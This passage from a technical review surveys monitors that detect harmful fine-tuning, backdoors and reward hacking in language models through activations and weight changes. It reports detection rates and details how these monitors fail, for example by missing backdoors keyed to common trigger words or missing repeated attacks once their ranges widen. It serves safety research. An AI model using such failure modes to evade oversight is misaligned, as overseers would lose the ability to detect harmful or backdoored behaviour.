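A monitor might also be reacting to any fine-tuning, harmful or not. To check, Nghiem and colleagues took 1,000 prompts about extreme sports and prepared two sets of answers, one reckless and one safety-conscious. They fine-tuned each model on each set with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs. For each model, the two sets of runs differed only in the answers.

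Models fine-tuned on the reckless answers gave misaligned responses 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, while those fine-tuned on the safe answers did so at most 0.5% of the time. Yet the safe answers shifted the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. The monitor still distinguished the two kinds of run reasonably well, predicting only 21% as much misbehaviour for the safe runs as for the reckless ones in Llama, and 39% as much in Qwen. Across all checkpoints, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were on Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

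This is better evidence than the main test that the monitor responds to harmful content, because the harmless runs were difficult ones.

Longer training causes more false alarms when the alarm uses only the first component, because drift builds up with every update. In harmless runs of 626 steps, such an alarm flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step count to the inputs reduced this to 2.8% on Gemma and zero on the other three models, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice. But it worked well only within a narrow range of thresholds. The alarm fired at an estimated danger probability of 50%. At 60% it would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and at 40% it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

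### When the old threshold stops working

The researchers then changed the conditions without recalibrating the monitor, except where the table says so.

| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, LoRA | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Same models, full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% |
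| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion, after recalibration | 16.4% | 0% |
| Start from an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, gradient boosting missed 21.5%, almost the same as the random forest. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, so the monitor still ranked checkpoints well and the main problem was the threshold. Lowering it from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but finding that value required labels from the new runs. Movement along the main direction took about 60 steps with LoRA but was complete within 10 steps with full fine-tuning. An engineer who saved a checkpoint every 10 steps would therefore see almost none of the movement during full fine-tuning.

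The last row probably reflects the monitor's definition of drift as change since the start of the run. A model that begins misaligned has no such drift to detect. Even after recalibration, at a threshold of 20%, the monitor missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones.

The monitor also needs dangerous checkpoints in its calibration data. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice data from calibration but kept the extreme-sports runs, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints on the advice datasets. When they removed the extreme-sports runs too, it missed 68%. For Qwen and Gemma, the remaining calibration data contained no checkpoint with a rate above 6%. A random forest predicts averages of its training values, so for those two models it could not have predicted a rate above the threshold.

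### Small doses of harmful data

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a few directions related to the model's persona exist before any harmful fine-tuning, and that bad data engage them at the first training step. Keeping these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced it. If this holds beyond the model tested, a monitor could warn of misalignment before it appears in the model's behaviour.

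*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. This feature became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, and the paper suggests using it to identify suspicious training data.

In an informal experiment on two small Llama models, activations shifted at much lower proportions of bad training data than behaviour did. The experiment trained the models on different mixes of good and bad medical advice and compared each result with a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they moved 45% as far. Language models grading the answers to open-ended questions detected no clear misalignment until all the advice was bad. With questions optimised to reveal misalignment, they began to detect it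 at 50%.

Neither result gives a lead time, because both come from comparing finished models trained on different mixtures. Measuring lead time requires following one model as training continues. A model trained on 5% bad advice might never become noticeably harmful, so an alarm on it would be correct for an engineer looking for contaminated data but could be false for one trying to predict harmful behaviour.

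The informal experiment also lacks the comparison needed to set a threshold. Two models trained on good advice with different random seeds would have somewhat different activations too. Without measuring that difference, nobody can tell whether a movement of 28% is unusual.

### Monitoring along the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan use the spectrum of the weight change to decide which activations to watch. Their method, WeightWatch, needs the weights of the original and fine-tuned models but no fine-tuning data and no examples of harm. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the output for an activation a changes by

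ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

where the σᵢ are the singular values of ΔW, from largest to smallest, and vᵢ and uᵢ are the matching input and output directions. The first few uᵢ are therefore the directions in which fine-tuning can change the output most. The monitor works in four steps:

1. Compute ΔW for two matrices in every layer, those that write the results of the attention block and the feed-forward block.
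2. Keep the top 20 output directions of each, or 40 per layer.
3. On normal traffic, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction.
4. Raise an alarm when a token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

If n normal inputs arrive in random order, the latest has the highest value in a given direction with probability 1/n and the lowest with probability 1/n. Across t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% would take about 256,000 normal inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input is often the most extreme in several directions at once.

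Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor was trained | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on normal chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, multiple-trigger attack | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
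| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The 93% to 100% detection range in the paper's summary leaves out the weak result in the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic, so the monitor had already included them in its ranges. Detection was much better in a repeat of the test with other words. For the same reason, the monitor would miss an identical second attack once it had widened a range to include the first, so an operator has to act on the first alarm.

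In most of these tests the alarm came before the model wrote its first word, so it gave early warning of a harmful answer. But it did not warn the operator during fine-tuning, because it went off only when somebody used the trigger, and by then the backdoor was already in the model.

Direction again mattered more than size. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, a baseline that used only the size of the activation difference between models caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on each model, with a false-alarm rate below 2%.

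Results were less consistent for models trained to "forget" a topic. WeightWatch flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten material and at most 1.8% of normal conversations.

Supervised monitors can also track a fine-tuned model as it generates text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trained classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The signals often appeared early in the model's reasoning, but that alone doesn't show how long before the first harmful step they appeared.

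### Checking an update for a backdoor

A company that regularly updates a model may want to know whether the latest update planted a backdoor, without waiting for an input that triggers it. Pasini and colleagues designed their histogram test, MIST, for this. It compares an update with 15 simulated harmless ones, each made by training a model on half the trusted data and fine-tuning it on the other half.

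MIST was tested on small image classifiers, using four datasets and eight kinds of backdoor. Its average accuracy was 0.95, against 0.75 for the best of three existing detectors. It caught 286 of 320 backdoored models (89%) and raised no false alarms on 40 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. Detection rates ranged from 100% on traffic signs to 71% on faces.

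The monitor's accuracy fell to 0.89 after the model received one more harmless update, because false alarms rose from none to 6 of the 40 clean models (15%). The detection rate rose slightly, from 89% to 93%. At these rates, if one update in 100 contained a backdoor, only about 6% of alarms would be real. Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the baseline when new clean data become available. This requires training 15 pairs of models, which is practical for a small classifier but not for large language models.

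### Can the weight change alone reveal harm?

Gupta proposes a test that would run no prompts. It would look for large singular values in the weight change, using the detectability threshold √γ described earlier. Here γ is the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer one.

The argument depends on how an update's strength is spread across directions. Suppose its structured part has a total strength of 16. A direction stands out from the noise only if its strength is above √γ, which is 1 for a square matrix. The update is therefore visible if it is spread evenly over 8 directions, with a strength of 2 in each, but not if it is spread over 32, with 0.5 in each. In general, an evenly spread update of total strength τ is visible only if it uses fewer than τ/√γ directions.

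By Gupta's theorems, then, the test can distinguish a concentrated update from a diffuse one of the same size. Using it to distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones requires assuming that harmful fine-tuning is concentrated and harmless fine-tuning is diffuse. Gupta says the whole method depends on this assumption and reports no experiment. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training a single added direction, which gives some support to the claim that harmful fine-tuning is concentrated. The claim that harmless fine-tuning is diffuse has not been tested with updates of equal size.

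WeightWatch gives some reason to doubt it. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the top directions of the weight changes in three ordinary instruction-tuned models and found that many had recognisable harmless themes, including emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They did not measure whether these directions would pass Gupta's threshold, but harmless training evidently also produces structure in the top directions. The optimiser also affects how concentrated the weight changes are. Muon, for example, is designed to spread each update almost evenly over directions, whatever the data.

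The deciding experiment would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful data and another on harmless data, match the sizes of the two weight changes, and count the directions above the threshold in each. It would need full fine-tuning, because LoRA limits the number of directions in advance.

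## What changes does a spectrum miss, and what harmless changes set it off?

Any monitor that reduces activations to one number can fail to distinguish very different states, as the first principal component did with two Llama models in the previous section. Some causes of these errors make a monitor miss real changes, others make it react to harmless ones, and several do both.

### Same eigenvalues, different directions

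Suppose a layer produces two numbers per input, one reflecting a text's topic and the other its tone. On trusted data their covariance matrix is diag(4, 1), meaning they have variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance. In a new batch it is diag(1, 4), so tone now varies more than topic. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1 both times, so the normalised entropy (0.72), the effective rank (1.65) and every other score computed from eigenvalues alone stay the same.

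Mahalanobis distance detects this swap because it measures the new batch against the trusted covariance. The average squared distance rises from 2 to 1/4 + 4/1, or 4.25. But a rise in one variance can offset a fall in the other. If the variances become 6 and 0.5, the average is 6/4 + 0.5/1, which is 2 again. The distance also doesn't depend on which side of the mean an activation is on. And it falls when activations cluster around the mean, so a monitor with only an upper threshold would miss a collapse.

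A monitor can instead compare the top eigenvectors of the two batches, which in this example are 90 degrees apart. This comparison ignores the size of the variance and misses changes outside the directions it tracks. It also raises false alarms when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. If the variances go from 2.1 and 2.0 to 2.0 and 2.1, the top eigenvector again turns by 90 degrees, although each variance has changed by only 0.1. Tracking the two directions together as one subspace prevents that false alarm, but then the monitor misses real swaps between them.

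Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, provides an example from language models. The study computes the covariance between the tokens of a multiple-choice prompt and follows its effective rank from layer to layer. The rank falls to a minimum partway through the network and then rises again. In tests on three models, replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one left the minimum at the same layer, and the profiles before and after had a correlation of 0.997. The prompt no longer contained a right answer, but the shape of the profile barely changed. (A correlation ignores a uniform rise or fall, so the overall level could have moved.)

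Tracking which tokens vary together recovers some of the information that the eigenvalues lose. Eliasof compared how strongly the context varied with the correct answer and with the wrong ones. Changing "left of" to "right of" affected this comparison more than renaming the people did, even though the prompts had the same number of tokens. An operator could rarely use this measure, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

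### A few huge numbers swamp the rest

The earlier example with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 had a normalised entropy of 0.875. Replacing the 4 with 100 lowers it to 0.146, although the variance in the other three directions is unchanged. From there, doubling the last eigenvalue from 1 to 2 raises the entropy to 0.174, but so does reducing the largest from 100 to 80. Ordinary fluctuation in the dominant direction can therefore hide or imitate a change elsewhere.

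Language models routinely produce spectra like this because of the very long first-token activations described earlier. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these massive activations to extreme values that one or two early feed-forward blocks write into a few coordinates. Later blocks add to the activation instead of replacing it, so the extreme values persist until blocks near the end cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign.

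| Model | Layers | Extreme values appear in layer | Extreme values cancel in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The affected tokens are usually also attention sinks, which other tokens attend to heavily whatever the text is about. Sun and colleagues found that suppressing either phenomenon need not make the model worse at predicting text, so an extreme spectrum does not indicate how well a model works.

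Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured the effect of rescaling on a healthy Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1,024 dimensions. Rescaling here means giving every token's activation the same length before computing the covariance.

| Layer | Rescaled? | Share of variance in top direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | No | 99.5% | 1.06 |
| 14 of 28 | Yes | 5.8% | 309 |
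| Last | No | 13.4% | 193 |
| Last | Yes | 13.1% | 192 |

Effective rank cannot go below 1, so the unscaled score at layer 14 cannot fall further and could not signal a collapse at any threshold. Rescaling makes little difference at the last layer, where Wang recorded activations after the model's final normalisation step.

Leaving the first token's activation out of the matrix is simpler than rescaling. It should also lose little information, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that this activation becomes nearly the same for every input. Deleting the token that marks the start of a text is not a substitute. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that deleting it affects the sink only in the shallowest layers, and that models without such a token also have a sink at the first position.

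Position is also an unreliable guide. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), moving the start token to the sixteenth position made a sink and massive activations appear there. A monitor should therefore look for unusually long activations at every position and compare each length with the typical length in the same text. A fixed limit on length could fail on Gemma 7B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's activation in that model is long from the start and comes to dominate because the others shrink. They also note that a text can contain several massive activations, so removing one may not be enough.

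Neither remedy restores an even spectrum. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured how well the tokens that receive the most attention can be separated from the rest. A single sink token caused most of the overlap, but some overlap remained without it. In Eliasof's data, 99.97% of model–prompt pairs had their lowest effective rank at an intermediate layer, and 91% still did after rescaling, so part of the dip in effective rank in the middle layers has another cause.

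Rescaling also discards each activation's length, which may itself be a sign of trouble, so developers who rescale should monitor length separately.

A few coordinates can still dominate after the long tokens are removed. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) called these "rogue dimensions" and proposed dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Wang decided against this because differences in variance between coordinates are part of what the monitor measures. A compromise is to divide by standard deviations computed on trusted data, so a coordinate whose variance later triples still stands out.

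### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Detectors that use a classifier's internal features can miss inputs from a new source. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its activations for the two overlapped.

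Even when the activations differ, most directions may be irrelevant. Li and colleagues chose the directions that best separated ImageNet photographs from a particular set of novel images, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing these directions required examples of the novel images, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

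A better description of normal data does not solve this problem. In one of their examples, normal values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalous values follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. Scoring each value by its distance from the true normal mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Using the value itself as the score gives 0.92, but only a developer who knows that anomalies lie above the mean would choose that score.

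Li and colleagues also tested this on an ImageNet classifier. They gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats every direction equally. The result described normal images less accurately but detected novel ones better. By contrast, low-variance directions provided the best evidence in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, described earlier. The best weighting depends on the anomaly, and trusted data contain no information about that.

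The usual response is to improve the detector or the model, and Li and colleagues examine several ways of doing so. One is to add an "anything else" category during training. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Larger models trained on more data did better. But even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, their best classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, despite being trained on both normal and novel images.

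Li and colleagues go too far in calling this remaining error irreducible. Their best classifier was linear, and a non-linear detector can sometimes separate groups that a linear one cannot, as in the earlier example of a point at the centre of a ring. Language models may also be less vulnerable than a classifier with three categories, because representing many more distinctions helps them predict text. But neither point implies that unusual activations are harmful.

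Many ordinary changes shift the spectrum. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on three standard text collections, and the participation ratio differed by up to a factor of three. In Eliasof's data, prompt length, formatting and activation size together explained 62% of the variation in how far effective rank rose after its minimum. Eliasof also measured how strongly the answer options varied together, compared with the variation within each option. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning sometimes moved this ratio more than changing the meaning did.

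A change in the mix of correct answers could also set off a detector. In the quirky-model experiments, Johnston and colleagues found an unintended difference in the questions about city populations. The correct answer was "true" for every normal prompt in one of their sets of easier questions, but for none of the normal prompts in the test. A detector could have treated normal test prompts as unusual because the model was about to give the other answer. This may help explain why the spectral scores did so badly on that task with Llama, although quantum entropy was perfect on the same task with Mistral.

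Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want to detect a change or want the model to keep working despite it. If a medical model works well on scans from a new hospital, for example, an alarm on every scan is a nuisance.

### When the trusted data contain the problem

Adding harmless novelties to the trusted data stops these false alarms, because the monitor then learns to treat them as normal. Harmful behaviour in the trusted data has the same effect. Suppose normal activations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and a harmful behaviour shifts them by 5. If a share ε of the trusted data shows this behaviour, the estimated mean moves towards it and the estimated variance grows. A typical harmful activation is then

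5(1 − ε) / √(1 + 25ε(1 − ε))

standard deviations from the mean.

| Share of trusted data that is harmful | Distance of a typical harmful activation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 |

When some of the trusted data is harmful, making the harmful behaviour more extreme hardly makes it easier to detect. However large the shift, the distance cannot exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the harmful fraction of the trusted data. This limit is 3 when ε is 10%. The threshold also becomes less effective. If a developer sets it at the score that 5% of held-out trusted data exceed, and 10% of those data are harmful, at least half of the harmful examples will fall below it.

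WeightWatch's weakest result, on trigger words that were common in normal traffic, is an example.

Robust estimates of the mean and covariance, such as those in SPECTRE, can tolerate some contamination but assume most of the data are clean. Johnston and colleagues point out that, unlike SPECTRE, their set-up assumes a clean trusted set and anomalies that are common in the test data. Neither set-up covers a harmful behaviour so common that it looks normal. To find one, someone has to examine what the model does on the trusted data.

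A monitor that works on accidental anomalies may also fail against someone who is deliberately trying to avoid it.

### The same score in another model or another run

An effective rank that is healthy for one model may not be healthy for others. The perceptron's entropy collapsed without grokking, and *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* found no common threshold for norms or stable rank.

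Chakraborty and colleagues compared internal measures with benchmark scores in eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Models with higher effective rank and participation ratio tended to score lower on all three benchmarks, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to reach the usual significance threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Models with similar scores could also differ greatly in their internal measures. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored about the same on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B had a much lower effective rank.

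The measures tracked performance more closely on a task that the researchers designed themselves, completing symbolic patterns. Models with lower effective rank scored higher on it, even after accounting for model size. On an established task, closing brackets correctly, the relationship was weaker and not significant. The ranking of models also depends on how a developer summarises the measurements. Chakraborty and colleagues ranked models by their highest effective rank over prompts of different lengths. Using the lowest instead produced a ranking whose rank correlation with the original was −0.31.

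A change in architecture alone can shift the spectrum. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied a gate that multiplies each number in the attention output by a learned value between 0 and 1. In earlier work, this gate cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable. Kim and colleagues compared activations before and after the gate in a model with about 1 billion parameters. After the gate, the largest eigenvalue was smaller and the effective rank was higher. Directions closely aligned with the attention sinks kept 74% of their variance, measured after standardising each coordinate, while weakly aligned directions kept 94.5%. If a company added such a gate to its next model, a monitor calibrated on the old one could raise a false alarm.

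Even within one model, the same score can move in opposite directions for different failures. Researchers who study image models treat falling rank as a sign of degradation, and studies of networks that lose their ability to learn new tasks also report falling rank. Wang tested whether falling rank signals degradation by fine-tuning the small Qwen3 model in several ways, with three random seeds each. The table gives averages after 1,000 steps. RankMe, the version of effective rank that uses singular values, is computed on centred activations.

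| Training | Loss on held-out text | RankMe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 813 | 175 |
| The same eight examples repeated | 4.43 | 878 | 329 |
| Learning rate 15 times as high | 3.15 | Lower than healthy | 183 |

Repeating eight examples raised the loss by 75%. It also nearly doubled the effective rank, because variance spread from the dominant direction into many weaker ones. A monitor that raises an alarm only when rank falls would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. With the high learning rate, RankMe fell but effective rank did not change significantly.

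The result also depended on small choices in the calculation, such as centring. In a second experiment, where the runs branched off from a healthy run, the high learning rate lowered centred RankMe in all three seeds, but uncentred RankMe rose in two of them.

Wang then built a monitor that combines several scores and raises an alarm when any of them moves too far in either direction. It detected all three kinds of damage in every test, within 10 to 60 steps of the start of the harmful training. The direction of the change also helped identify the cause, since rank rose with repeated data and fell with the other two kinds of damage. But the monitor warned earlier than the loss on held-out text in only one of nine tests, by a single 10-step interval. Calibrated on only two healthy runs, it also raised false alarms on a third.
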